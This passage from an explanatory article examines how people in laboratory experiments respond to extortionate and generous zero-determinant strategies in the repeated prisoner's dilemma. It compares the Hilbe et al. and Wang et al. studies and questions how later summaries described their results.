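# How people respond to extortionate strategies in laboratory experiments

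## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and extortionate strategies

An extortionate strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties, makes cooperation the other player's most profitable course but keeps most of the resulting gain for its user. The computational scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson first described such strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). They argued that an opponent who cares only about their own earnings will end up cooperating fully and taking the smaller share. Since 2013 experimenters have tested whether people behave this way by having them play for money against computer programs that follow an extortionate rule. The results conflict. In some conditions people withheld cooperation at a cost to themselves, and extortion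 earned less than a generous rule did. In others they eventually cooperated, and extortion was profitable.

### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two accomplices are held in separate cells. A prosecutor tells each that if only one confesses, that one will go free and the other will serve a long sentence. If both confess, both will go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both will get a token sentence. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story and the name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

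In the laboratory, players earn points that convert to money instead of receiving prison sentences. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Two cooperators earn R = 3 points each, and two defectors earn P = 1 each. When only one player cooperates, the cooperator earns S = 0 and the defector earns T = 5. Defecting therefore earns a player 2 more points than cooperating against a cooperator, and 1 more against a defector. Mutual cooperation still earns each player more than mutual defection, and more than taking turns exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 points per round.

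If the players meet only once, the argument for defecting is strong. If they meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did earlier, so cooperating now may bring cooperation later. The best-known rule for responding is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It performed best in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and many readers concluded from them that fair play wins.

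Tit for tat is a memory-one strategy, a rule that sets the chance of cooperating based only on the outcome of the previous round. Four probabilities describe such a rule, one for each possible outcome. With the player's own move written first, the outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, and tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). A fifth probability gives the chance of cooperating in the first round.

Press and Dyson proved that against a memory-one player, any strategy, however long its memory, yields the same average payoffs as some memory-one strategy would. A person facing a memory-one program therefore gains no advantage by basing choices on the last fifty rounds instead of just the last one, because the program's choices depend only on the last round.

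### How one player can fix the ratio of gains

Press and Dyson's main result is that some memory-one strategies force a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant (ZD) strategies. The payoff formula contains a determinant, a number calculated from a square array of numbers. One column of this array depends only on one player's four probabilities, so that player can choose them to make the determinant zero, which produces the straight-line relation.

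Press found the first examples by accident, as he recalled in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. His program to search for stable strategies kept crashing at points that all lay on a plane. The program relied on a player's strategy always affecting that player's own score, which is not the case at those points.

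An extortionate strategy is a ZD strategy that fixes the ratio of the two players' surpluses. A player's surplus is what they earn per round above P, the payoff for mutual defection. If χ (chi) is a number greater than one, the relation is:

extortioner's surplus = χ × other player's surplus

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the four probabilities that produce this relation are 1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4) and 0. The second parameter, φ (phi), can take any value above zero up to 1/(4χ + 1) and does not affect the ratio. Setting χ to 1 and φ to its maximum of 1/5 gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit for tat, the limiting case in which the extortioner demands nothing extra.

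The program that experimenters call "strong extortion" has χ = 3 and φ = 1/13. It defects in the first round, then cooperates with probability 0.692 after CC, 0.538 after DC, and 0 after CD or DD, where the first letter is the program's own last move. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) used it in the first experiment with people, and *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) used it again. Like tit for tat, the program always defects after the other player has defected, but it cooperates only some of the time after the other player has cooperated, whereas tit for tat always does.

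A short calculation shows why these numbers hold the surpluses at three to one. The table compares the program's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, with its chance of cooperating next.

| Last round (program's move first) | Program's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Program's surplus minus three times the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.692 | −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
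| CD | 0 | −13/13 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 0.538 | +7/13 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the last column is thirteen times the change. Over a long game, the changes must average zero because a probability cannot keep rising or falling forever. The last column must then average zero too, which means that the program's surplus is three times the person's, however the person plays.

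Experiments have a finite number of rounds, so the relation holds only approximately. The same reasoning shows that the expected total of the last column stays between 0 and 13 points however long the game lasts. Over the 60 rounds of the first experiment, that is at most 0.22 points a round on average, though individual games vary more by chance. Ichinose and Masuda (2018) proved in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* that exact ZD strategies still exist in games that end at random, if the probability of another round is high enough.

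### What a person can earn against the program

Suppose a person always cooperates, so that only CC and DC can occur. If the program cooperates in a share x of rounds, then x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x), which gives x = 7/11, or about 64%. The program earns 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 3.73. The person earns 3 points in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.91. The surpluses are 2.73 for the program and 0.91 for the person.

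A person who cooperates at random half the time brings the program's cooperation rate down to 29%. The program earns 2.56 points a round and the person 1.52, so the surpluses are 1.56 and 0.52, again three to one. Against a person who always defects, the program never starts to cooperate, so both earn 1 point a round and neither has a surplus.

Full cooperation is the person's best reply, and the payoffs in single rounds show where the gain comes from. If both sides have settled into mutual defection and the person cooperates once, the person loses 1 point by earning 0 instead of 1. The program then cooperates in the next round with probability 0.538. A person who has gone back to defecting gains 4 points when that happens, or 2.15 on average, for a net gain of a little over 1 point. When the program is also cooperating, a person who cooperates gives up 2 points by earning 3 instead of 5.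 This raises the program's chance of cooperating in the next round from 0 to 0.692, which is worth an average of 2.77 points to a person who then defects and at least 2.08 to one who cooperates again.

Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting in every situation, but sometimes only slightly more. The reward also comes a round later and only with some probability, so a person following the moves could easily miss the benefit.

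The program's score also depends on the person's cooperation. Against someone who cooperates at random with a constant probability, the program earns the 3 points a round that steady mutual cooperation would have given it only if that probability is at least two thirds. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) pointed out in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that any two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero.

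### The generous program

To find out how people respond to extortion, experimenters usually compare it with a generous strategy, another type of ZD strategy. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that generous strategies did far better than extortionate ones in evolving populations, in all but the smallest groups. A generous strategy uses mutual cooperation, which earns each player 3 points, as its baseline instead of mutual defection. If average earnings fall below 3 points, the generous player's shortfall is a fixed multiple of the other player's. The generous player can match the other player's earnings but never exceed them.

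The "strong generosity" program cooperates in the first round and then with probabilities 1, 0.182, 1 and 0.364 after CC, CD, DC and DD. If the person always cooperates, both cooperate in every round and earn 3. If the person always defects, the program still cooperates in about 31% of rounds, earning 0.69 while the person earns 2.23. The program falls short of 3 by 2.31 and the person by 0.77, so the three-to-one ratio now disadvantages the program.

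| Person's play | Extortion: program's average | Extortion: person's average | Generosity: program's average | Generosity: person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 | 2.06 | 2.69 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.23 |

A person who moves from full defection to full cooperation gains 0.91 points a round against the extortionate program and 0.77 against the generous one. The financial incentive to cooperate is therefore similar in both cases and slightly stronger under extortion, so if people cooperate less with the extortioner, a weaker incentive cannot be the reason.

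Hilbe and colleagues also used a milder pair of programs with a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Mild extortion cooperates with probabilities 0.857, 0, 0.786 and 0. Against a person who cooperates fully, it earns 3.31 points and the person earns 2.54. Mild generosity cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.077, 1 and 0.154, and a person who defects fully against it earns 1.57 points. Full cooperation gains a person 1.54 points against mild extortion and 1.43 against mild generosity, so the incentives are again similar.

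Even with equal incentives, cooperation is harder to sustain with the extortionate program than with the generous one. If a person plays tit for tat with the generous program, which opens with cooperation, both cooperate in every round and earn 3 points each per round. The extortionate program opens with a defection, which the person copies, and within a few rounds both are defecting for good and earning 1 point each. The person follows the same rule in both games, but an experimenter who saw only the cooperation rates might think the person had recognised extortion and decided to resist it.

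### The prediction, and a doubt about it

Press and Dyson's prediction is about what they called an evolutionary player, who keeps adjusting their strategy to raise their own score without considering the other player's score or plans. In the Edge discussion, the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary", arguing that populations evolve whereas a single player adapts. "Payoff-seeking learner" is more accurate. Because cooperation raises the learner's own payoff, the learner should give in and cooperate fully or almost fully with the extortioner.

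Press and Dyson had numerical evidence for this but no general proof. They simulated a learner who made many small adjustments, each raising the learner's score, against an extortioner with a ratio of five to one. The runs differed in how easily the learner could change each of the four probabilities. Every run ended at the maximum for both sides, 3.94 points for the extortioner and 1.59 for the learner.

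Jing Chen and Aleksey Zinger later gave the first proof, according to Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), who extend it in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* to players who value later payoffs less than earlier ones. In the extended theorem, the extortioner's strategy stays fixed, and the learner may start with any strategy and make any change that raises their expected payoff, stopping only when no improvement remains. All such paths end in full cooperation. The theorem requires that T + S exceed 2P, which the laboratory payoffs satisfy (5 against 2), and that players not discount the future too heavily.

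The theorem assumes that the learner always knows which of two strategies has the higher expected payoff, but a person in a laboratory has to infer this from partly random moves. Even so, the theorem implies that someone who wants only to earn as much as possible should gradually move towards full cooperation, given enough experience, and the experiments can use this as a benchmark.

Press and Dyson doubted that every opponent would play this way. An opponent might have what they called a theory of mind, and so see the extortioner as a player who could change its own strategy in response to events. For such an opponent, they wrote, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes an ultimatum game.

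In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed amounts; if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. In practice, proposers offer 41.5% of the sum on average, and the lowest share responders will accept averages 27.1%, according to several meta-analyses summarised in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026). Responders reject about 16% of offers, and they reject low offers far more often than high ones. Responders typically reject offers below a fifth of the sum, according to *Know your neighbor*, a study of social context and fairness.

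A person who gives in to the strong extortion program in the laboratory receives one quarter of the combined surplus, slightly less than the average minimum that ultimatum-game responders accept. Giving in to the mild program yields 40%, close to an ordinary ultimatum offer. The comparison is rough, but if people applied the same standards to both settings, many would reject the strong program's terms and most would accept the mild one's.

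The analogy is loose in some respects. A responder sees the proposed split before deciding, whereas a person facing an extortioner has to infer it from many rounds in which the program cooperates only some of the time. The person can also refuse in some rounds and not in others, by withholding cooperation even though cooperating would earn more, while a responder accepts or rejects once. The relative losses are the same, though, because the strong extortion program loses three points for each point of surplus that a person gives up, just as a proposer loses three quarters of the sum when a responder rejects an offer of one quarter.

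Refusing an extortioner's terms can improve them only if the extortioner is able to change its strategy. Press and Dyson described an opponent who refuses in the hope of better terms, and they advised the extortioner to consider responding by lowering χ, perhaps to 1. If the extortioner has instead fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, the opponent only loses money by holding out. The strong and mild programs in the laboratory are fixed in this way, but participants who do not know that cannot rule out that resisting will earn them more.

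## The view that people refuse extortion and make it unprofitable

The main evidence that people resist extortion comes from the first experiment on the subject, which Hilbe and colleagues ran in November and December 2013. Few participants cooperated fully with an extortionate program, although doing so would have earned them the most. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents but less than generous programs did. Hilbe and colleagues concluded that people care enough about fairness to give up money to oppose an extortioner, and that generosity is more profitable in the long run.

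### Sixty students and four programs

The participants were 60 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. They came in groups of six, sat behind opaque partitions, played under pseudonyms and could not talk to each other during or after the session. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to play 60 rounds against one of the four programs. Sixteen students faced strong extortion, 14 mild extortion, 14 mild generosity and 16 strong generosity. Each point was worth 10 euro cents, so mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 a round and mutual defection €0.10. Everyone also received €10 for attending.

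The students did not know that their opponent was a program. The instructions told them only that they would interact with an opponent for many rounds, as McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) report in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which includes a reanalysis of the data. Five other students were in the room, so a participant could easily have assumed that the opponent was one of them. The students also did not know the number of rounds, so they could not plan to defect in the last one.

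Because Hilbe and colleagues had people play against programs, they knew exactly how each opponent would respond, and that anyone who withheld cooperation was losing money. An experimenter cannot tell this when two people play each other, because the other player's strategy is unknown. Against someone who always defects, for example, defecting is the best reply. The generous programs, which offered similar rewards for cooperation, provided the comparison.

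### What the programs and the people earned

The table shows each program's average results. The cooperation rates are from McAvoy and colleagues. The last column shows what each program would have earned from a person who always cooperated.

| Program | People | People's cooperation rate | Program's earnings per round | Program's earnings with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 29.6% | €0.192 | €0.373 |
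| Mild extortion | 14 | 39.5% | €0.208 | €0.331 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 64.8% | €0.235 | €0.300 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 70.3% | €0.237 | €0.300 |

Together, the two generous programs earned 18% more than the two extortionate ones, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the two types were equally profitable. If everyone had cooperated fully, both extortionate programs would have earned more than both generous ones, and strong extortion would have earned the most. The actual order was the exact reverse, with strong extortion earning the least. However, it earned only 1.6 cents a round less than mild extortion, and with so few people in each group that gap could easily be chance.

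The people who faced strong extortion also did badly. They took home €17.65 on average, including the €10 fee, or about €0.128 a round. Full cooperation would have earned them €0.191 a round, which is about €3.80 more each over the whole game, and would have earned the program about €10.80 more. Those who faced strong generosity took home €26.78, or about €0.280 a round, close to the maximum of €0.30.

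The strong extortion program earned about 9.2 cents a round above the mutual-defection payoff, and its opponents earned about 2.8 cents above it. This ratio of 3.3 to 1 is close to the 3 to 1 that the theory predicts, and a difference that small can occur in a game of only 60 rounds. The program got its share of the gains, but the gains were small because people cooperated so little.

A person who cooperated at random in about 43% of rounds would have given the strong extortion program €0.237 a round, the same as the strong generous program earned. People actually cooperated in 30% of rounds. The generous program's advantage therefore depended on people withholding a good deal of cooperation, but cooperation far short of 100% would have reversed it.

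### How cooperation changed during the game

Over the whole game, people cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and in 67.7% against the generous ones. But in the first three rounds, they cooperated 31.3% of the time against both the strong extortionate program and the strong generous one.

Against the generous programs, average cooperation rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. Against the extortionate programs, it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Press and Dyson's argument predicts that a payoff-seeking learner should move towards full cooperation in both cases, but only the people facing generous programs behaved as predicted.

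Individuals differed a great deal. In the last ten rounds, ten of the 30 people facing extortion never cooperated, four always did, and the other 16 did so only in some rounds, so refusal in this experiment was more often partial than total. Of the 30 people facing generosity, one never cooperated in those rounds and 19 always did. Spanknebel and Pawelzik (2015), in *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games*, note the same range from constant defectors to constant cooperators, and attribute it to simple learning from rewards rather than a wish to punish.

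### Fairness

Hilbe and colleagues thought the low cooperation most likely arose because people cared about how the gains were divided as well as how much they earned. The other explanation they considered was that people wanted only to earn as much as possible but did not have enough time to learn that this required full cooperation, especially since the programs' moves were partly random. They doubted this because people did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complex and offered similar rewards. However, similar rewards do not make two programs equally easy to learn about, as the example of a person playing tit for tat showed.

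The four programs put money and fairness in conflict to different degrees. Full cooperation with a generous program brings a person both the highest possible earnings and equality, but full cooperation with a strongly extortionate program leaves the opponent earning nearly twice as much as the person. The only way to be sure of equal earnings against strong extortion is to defect throughout. Dislike of inequality is therefore a reason to withhold cooperation from the strongly extortionate program but not from the generous one.

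The most direct evidence about motives is a questionnaire that participants answered after the game. More than half said that considerations of equality had affected their decisions. This supports the fairness explanation only weakly. The figure includes participants who faced a generous program and never had to choose between equality and money. Participants also knew how the game had gone when they answered, and some may have found fairness an appealing explanation for defections they had made for other reasons.

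In the Max Planck Society's press release on the study, *Extortioners are only temporarily successful* (2014), Manfred Milinski, one of the experimenters, recalled that many participants were extremely frustrated and developed "real feelings of hatred" towards their unknown opponent. This suggests they were angry at an opponent they believed was a person, not just confused about how to earn more. But the press release does not report how many felt this way, or whether the angriest participants cooperated least.

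The results for mild extortion fit the fairness explanation less well. Judging by the ultimatum game, most people should have accepted the 40% share that the mild program offered. But people facing that program cooperated in only 39.5% of rounds, about ten percentage points more than those facing the strong program, which offered 25%. Either people demand a more equal split in a repeated game than in the ultimatum game, or something other than the split caused much of the low cooperation.

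It is also unclear how many participants could have recognised the unfairness, as Hilbe and colleagues acknowledged. They described an extortioner as looking like an ordinary player who returns cooperation for cooperation, with a slight bias in its own favour that only shows over many rounds. They suggested that the habit of conditional cooperation might protect people even if they don't recognise the unfairness.

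### Conditional cooperation

People in the experiment responded strongly to their opponent's last move. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Other experiments had found that many people cooperate mainly when others do. Hilbe and colleagues noted that this behaviour can have several causes, including conformity and a wish to enforce fair outcomes.

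The extortionate programs gave people far fewer cooperative moves to respond to than the generous programs did. Whenever only one player cooperates, that player falls 50 cents behind, so we can use the gap in earnings to calculate the difference in how often the two players cooperated. By this calculation, the strong extortion program cooperated in about 17% of rounds and the strong generous program in about 79%.

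The table shows how much of the result this habit could produce by itself. It compares the cooperation rates in the experiment with those that would follow in a long game if every participant cooperated with probability 0.811 after a cooperative move and 0.220 after a defection, regardless of anything else, including which program they faced.

| Program | Cooperation rate if everyone followed the average pattern | Actual cooperation rate |
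|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 33% | 30% |
| Mild extortion | 42% | 40% |
| Mild generosity | 60% | 65% |
| Strong generosity | 65% | 70% |

The match is close. People could have produced nearly the whole difference between the programs by returning cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, without noticing the extortion or objecting to it. The calculation does not prove that they did. Most of the cooperative moves came from the generous programs and most of the defections from the extortionate ones, so the two averages largely describe different people and could conceal a group that tended not to cooperate even when an extortioner did. Still, the figures of 81% and 22%, which Hilbe and colleagues presented alongside fairness as a reason why extortion failed, fit a habit of reciprocating at least as well as they fit a protest against extortion.

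### Refusal as costly punishment

Hilbe and colleagues also described withholding cooperation as an implicit form of costly punishment. Their experiment had no separate option for punishing, but refusing to cooperate reduced both players' earnings, as costly punishment does. When a person facing strong extortion cooperated in 10% fewer of the rounds, the person lost an average of €0.011 a round and the program lost €0.029, or about €0.66 and €1.74 over the 60 rounds.

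The program therefore lost about 2.6 cents for every cent that the person gave up. Hilbe and colleagues pointed out that this is close to the ratios in experiments on costly punishment, in which participants can pay to have money deducted from someone else. By that comparison, refusal was an affordable way to hurt an extortioner, but the program's rule keeps the ratio near three whatever the person's reasons for defecting.

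If people did intend to punish, they may have had different reasons. Some may have disliked being behind, and defecting reduces the gap whether or not the opponent ever changes. Others may have hoped to teach the opponent to offer better terms later. Milinski favoured this second explanation in the press release, where he described people as losing a little to exploiters and then punishing them "as a means of disciplining them". This might have worked with a human opponent, but the programs never changed their rules.

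### "Subdued" and "finally punished"

The data in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* do not show people first submitting and later rebelling, although the title seems to describe that sequence.

"Subdues" means only that the extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against. We can learn little about people from this, because an extortionate program of this kind cannot earn less than its opponent. It defects in the first round and then cooperates only if the person cooperated in the round before, so it can never have cooperated more often than the person. The player who cooperates more often earns less, so the worst the program can do is tie, as it would with a person who defected in all 60 rounds, when both would earn €0.10 a round. A subdued opponent is ordinarily one who gives in, and only four of the 30 people facing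 extortion were giving in by the end.

Cooperation with extortioners was low at the start and stayed low, though if anything it rose slightly. "Finally" is therefore also misleading if it means that people turned against the extortioner late in the game. Given the averages for the whole game and for its first and last ten rounds, the cooperation rate in the 40 rounds between must have been about 34%. Against the strong program, people cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds and 33.3% of the last three.

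Later summaries have nevertheless treated the title as an account of how participants' behavior changed during the game. The press release stated that sooner or later most people notice the other player's bad faith "and stop cooperating". Becks and Milinski (2019) wrote in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* that people accede to an extortionate computer for some time and then punish it. Milinski (2021) was more specific in the review article *Extortion*, writing that people accede in the first half of the 60 rounds and show a strong concern for fairness after that. The data for the group as a whole do not show this initial period of acceding.

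Some people may have followed this course, since average cooperation can stay level while some give up on it and others take it up. The ten people who never cooperated in the last ten rounds may include a few who had tried it earlier. But this would describe only part of the group, and others would have had to change in the opposite direction to keep the average level. Other summaries are closer to the results. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, say that people soon oppose exploitation, and Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, say that people often choose not to accede, out of concern for fairness. Both descriptions fit resistance from the beginning, though Chen and Fu treat the motive as settled.

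Cooperation was low from the first round, so the initial reluctance cannot have been a response to extortion, which takes many rounds to detect. If people had cooperated for 30 rounds and then stopped, that would have suggested that they had discovered the extortion and decided to punish it. Only the later change, when people cooperated more with the generous programs but not with the extortionate ones, can reflect their experience of the opponent.

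### How far the numbers can be trusted

The experiment was small, with 14 or 16 people per program. Hilbe and colleagues correctly treated each person's whole game as a single observation, which leaves only 30 observations on each side even when the strong and mild versions are combined. Cooperation differed clearly between the two strong programs. It differed in the same direction between the two mild programs, but McAvoy and colleagues report that this difference falls just short of statistical significance. The evidence that people hold back is therefore much better for an extortioner who demands three quarters of the gains than for one who demands 60%.

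All the participants were also first-year students of the same subject at two German universities, playing for around €10 to €20. Their sense of fairness and their willingness to pay for it may not be typical.

Wang and colleagues addressed part of this concern with an experiment at Zhejiang University in China. One of their conditions closely copied the German design, with the two strong programs, at least 60 rounds and no mention of a computer. It had 32 students per program, twice as many as the original. The generous program again earned significantly more than the extortionate one. People's cooperation again rose during the game against the generous program and showed no significant upward trend against the extortionate one.

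## The view that people give in once they have time and know they face a program

Wang and colleagues repeated the German result as part of a larger experiment to find out why people had not behaved as Press and Dyson's theory predicts. They suspected that sixty rounds might be too few for people to learn how a partly random program responds, and that people who did not know they were playing a program might have judged it as they would a person. When they gave people 500 rounds and also told them about the program, people cooperated as much with the extortionate program as with the generous one, and the extortionate program earned 30% more. Neither change alone had this effect.

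### Eight groups of students

The participants were 256 undergraduate and graduate students, 32 in each of eight conditions, which covered every combination of an extortionate or generous program, 60 or 500 rounds, and participants who did or didn't know they faced a program. They played against the two "strong" programs from the German experiment, with the same payoffs. Each student sat alone in a small room with a computer, and had pen and paper to record each round's choices and scores. After the 60th or 500th round, the game had a 10% chance of ending in each further round, so nobody could plan to defect in the last one.

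Wang and colleagues told the aware students that they would play against a fixed computer program, and the unaware students only that they would play against a fixed opponent. The German wording was close to the latter, but according to McAvoy and colleagues it mentioned an opponent and many rounds without calling the opponent fixed. All the students first practised a different game, matching pennies, against a computer. Some of the unaware students may therefore have suspected that their next opponent was also a computer, in which case the measured effect of awareness would be too small.

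The students in the long aware conditions played for about an hour and earned about 50 yuan on average, including 5 yuan for attending, according to an earlier paper from the same team (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*). At that rate, a student who always defected against the extortionate program would have taken home about 25 yuan, and one who always cooperated about 44.

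### Only the combination favoured extortion

The table shows which program earned more in each pair of conditions, and how people's cooperation changed during the game.

| Condition | Program that earned more | Cooperation with extortion | Cooperation with generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds, unaware | Generosity | No clear trend | Rose |
| 60 rounds, aware | No significant difference | No clear trend | Rose |
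| 500 rounds, unaware | Generosity | Fell slightly | Rose |
| 500 rounds, aware | Extortion | Rose | Rose |

Generosity won in the short unaware conditions, where Wang and colleagues kept to the German design. The reversal in the last row must therefore have more to do with what they changed than with any difference between Chinese and German students or between the two laboratories.

More time did not help the extortionate program when people didn't know they were playing against a program. The generous program's lead was statistically clearer after 500 rounds than after 60, and people's cooperation with the extortionate program drifted down. This drift is weak evidence that people turned against it. The correlation between cooperation and round number was −0.13 in the long game and −0.14 in the short one, and only the first is statistically significant, because the long game has more data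 points. The test also wrongly treats successive rounds as independent. We can be more confident that the 440 extra rounds brought unaware people no closer to full cooperation.

The effect of awareness is less certain in the short game. Generosity had a significant lead among the unaware students but not among the aware ones, and with 32 people per condition that difference could easily arise by chance. The effect is clear in the long game, where awareness turned a highly significant lead for generosity into a highly significant lead for extortion.

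### Why extortion earned more

The next table gives the averages for the long aware conditions. The programs' cooperation rates and the people's earnings are from Xu and colleagues.

| 500 rounds, aware | Extortion | Generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Program's earnings per round | 2.943 | 2.263 |
| Person's earnings per round | 1.703 | 2.746 |
| Person's cooperation rate | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| Person's cooperation rate, first 100 rounds | 56.3% | 51.3% |
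| Person's cooperation rate, last 100 rounds | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Program's cooperation rate | 43.6% | 74.1% |

People cooperated slightly more with the extortionate program, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If people cooperate at random with the same probability against both programs, the extortionate program earns more, with a lead that ranges from 0.31 points a round when people never cooperate to 0.73 when they always do. The generous program can earn more only if people cooperate with it more often, and often the difference must be large. To earn 2.943 points a round, it would have needed people to cooperate in about 96% of rounds.

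This also explains why the two programs tied in earnings in the short aware game. People cooperated significantly more with the generous program than with the extortionate one, as they did in both unaware games, but the extra cooperation only made up for the generous program's disadvantage.

Extortion's success in the long game, where people knew they faced a program, was also more modest than the theory suggests. Full cooperation from people would have given the extortionate program 3.73 points a round, but it averaged 2.943, just under the 3 points that steady mutual cooperation earns. Half of the 32 extortionate programs averaged more than 3 over the whole game. On average, people cooperated at close to the rate of roughly two thirds that an extortioner needs to earn 3 points.

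Over the 500 rounds as a whole, then, extortion earned no more than steady mutual cooperation would have. It won because the generous program fell 0.74 points short of the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation earns. A generous program earns only 0.69 points a round from someone who always defects. That person earns 2.23, more than anyone can earn from the extortionate program in the long run, so a student who never learned to cooperate with the generous program could still do fairly well.

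Some students seem to have done this. Cooperation rates varied much more among students against the generous program (a standard deviation of 35 percentage points) than against extortion (20 points). The generous program lost as much on average as it would have if 10 of the 32 students had always defected and the other 22 had always cooperated, although the students' actual behavior was less extreme.

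However, the generous program had also done poorly in the German experiment, where it earned the equivalent of 2.37 points a round, slightly more than in the long aware game. The extortionate program earned 1.92 points a round in Germany and 2.94 in the long aware game. The comparison is rough because the students were different, but nearly all of the change was in the extortionate program's earnings, and people cooperated with it about twice as much as in Germany.

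In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program also did better than it would have from steady mutual cooperation, averaging 3.127 points rather than 3. The margin was small but statistically significant, and significantly more than half of the programs scored above 3 in the later rounds. No other condition produced this result. It is the experiment's best evidence for Press and Dyson's prediction, because the extortioner earned more from people than it could have under a fair arrangement.

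### How far people gave in

On average, the students cooperated in 75.7% of the last hundred rounds. They had moved a long way towards the full cooperation that the theory predicts, but more rounds might not have got them there, because the upward trend lasted for only about half of the 500 rounds, as Xu and colleagues note.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some people's cooperation never improved. They suggest that these people either failed to see that cooperating would earn them more or deliberately refused to cooperate. People averaged 1.70 points a round against the extortionate program, out of a possible 1.91, so someone earning the average had little left to gain and might not have noticed that they could earn more.

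The clearest difference from the German experiment is how people responded to a defection. The German students cooperated only 22% of the time after their opponent defected, averaged over all four programs. In the long aware game, people facing extortion cooperated 61% of the time after a defection and 78% of the time after a cooperative move. Wang and colleagues also found that people were more likely to cooperate after a defection when they knew they faced a program.

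In the long game in which people knew they faced a program, the extortioner defected in 56% of rounds, so people who answer most defections with defection will rarely cooperate with it, however long they play. Those who keep cooperating will earn more and see how the program responds to cooperation. The program cooperates only if the person cooperated in the previous round, so someone who has settled into defection gets no evidence that cooperation would be rewarded.

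Xu and colleagues argue that conditional cooperation cannot explain why people cooperated so often after the program defected. People did cooperate more often after the program cooperated, but this may not reflect reciprocity. The extortionate program cooperates only right after the person has cooperated, so someone who tended to repeat their own last choice would produce the same pattern.

People also cooperated with the extortionate program early on, in 56% of the first hundred rounds, compared with 34% for the two extortionate programs combined over the whole German game. The students who knew they faced a program either learned quickly or approached the game differently from the start.

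### From "outperforms" to "can outperform"

In 2015, Xu and colleagues concluded that extortion outperforms generosity in the long run, that most people gradually give in to it, and that behaviour was evolving towards full cooperation. They based this on only the two long conditions in which players knew they faced a computer, with 64 students who played on 19 and 21 November 2014. The team's 2016 paper includes the same results alongside six further conditions, none of which gave extortion a significant lead, and it makes a weaker claim. Its title says that extortion "can" outperform generosity, and its abstract limits the finding to long games in which people know they face a computer.

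The evidence supports only the smaller claim. With two conditions, Xu and colleagues could not tell whether length, awareness or the combination had made the difference. Time alone was not enough for the unaware students who played 500 rounds, although their emphasis on the long run might have suggested it would be. If the team ran the larger design's other six conditions after those two days in November, it did not randomly assign students to the aware and unaware games, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

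Wang and colleagues go too far, even in the published paper, when they write that people facing an extortionate strategy cannot avoid being extorted unless they can leave the game. People can keep the extortioner's lead small by withholding cooperation. In the other three pairs of conditions, participants withheld enough cooperation that extortion earned no more than generosity.

In his review, Milinski plays down the disagreement, writing that the follow-up "found similar results" when people knew that their opponent was a computer. He had just noted that extortioners earned more than the people they played and that people earned more by cooperating, and the follow-up did find both. But the program's rule makes both nearly inevitable. The experiments were meant to settle whether extortion or generosity earns more from people, and in the long game where people knew they faced a program, the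 result was the opposite of the German one.

Milinski also cites both experiments for the claim that people first give in and later punish. In the long game where players knew they faced a program, average cooperation with the extortioner was higher in the last hundred rounds than in the first hundred. Only the long game where players didn't know this showed anything like a later turn against the extortioner, and cooperation fell only slightly.

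### What a longer game changes

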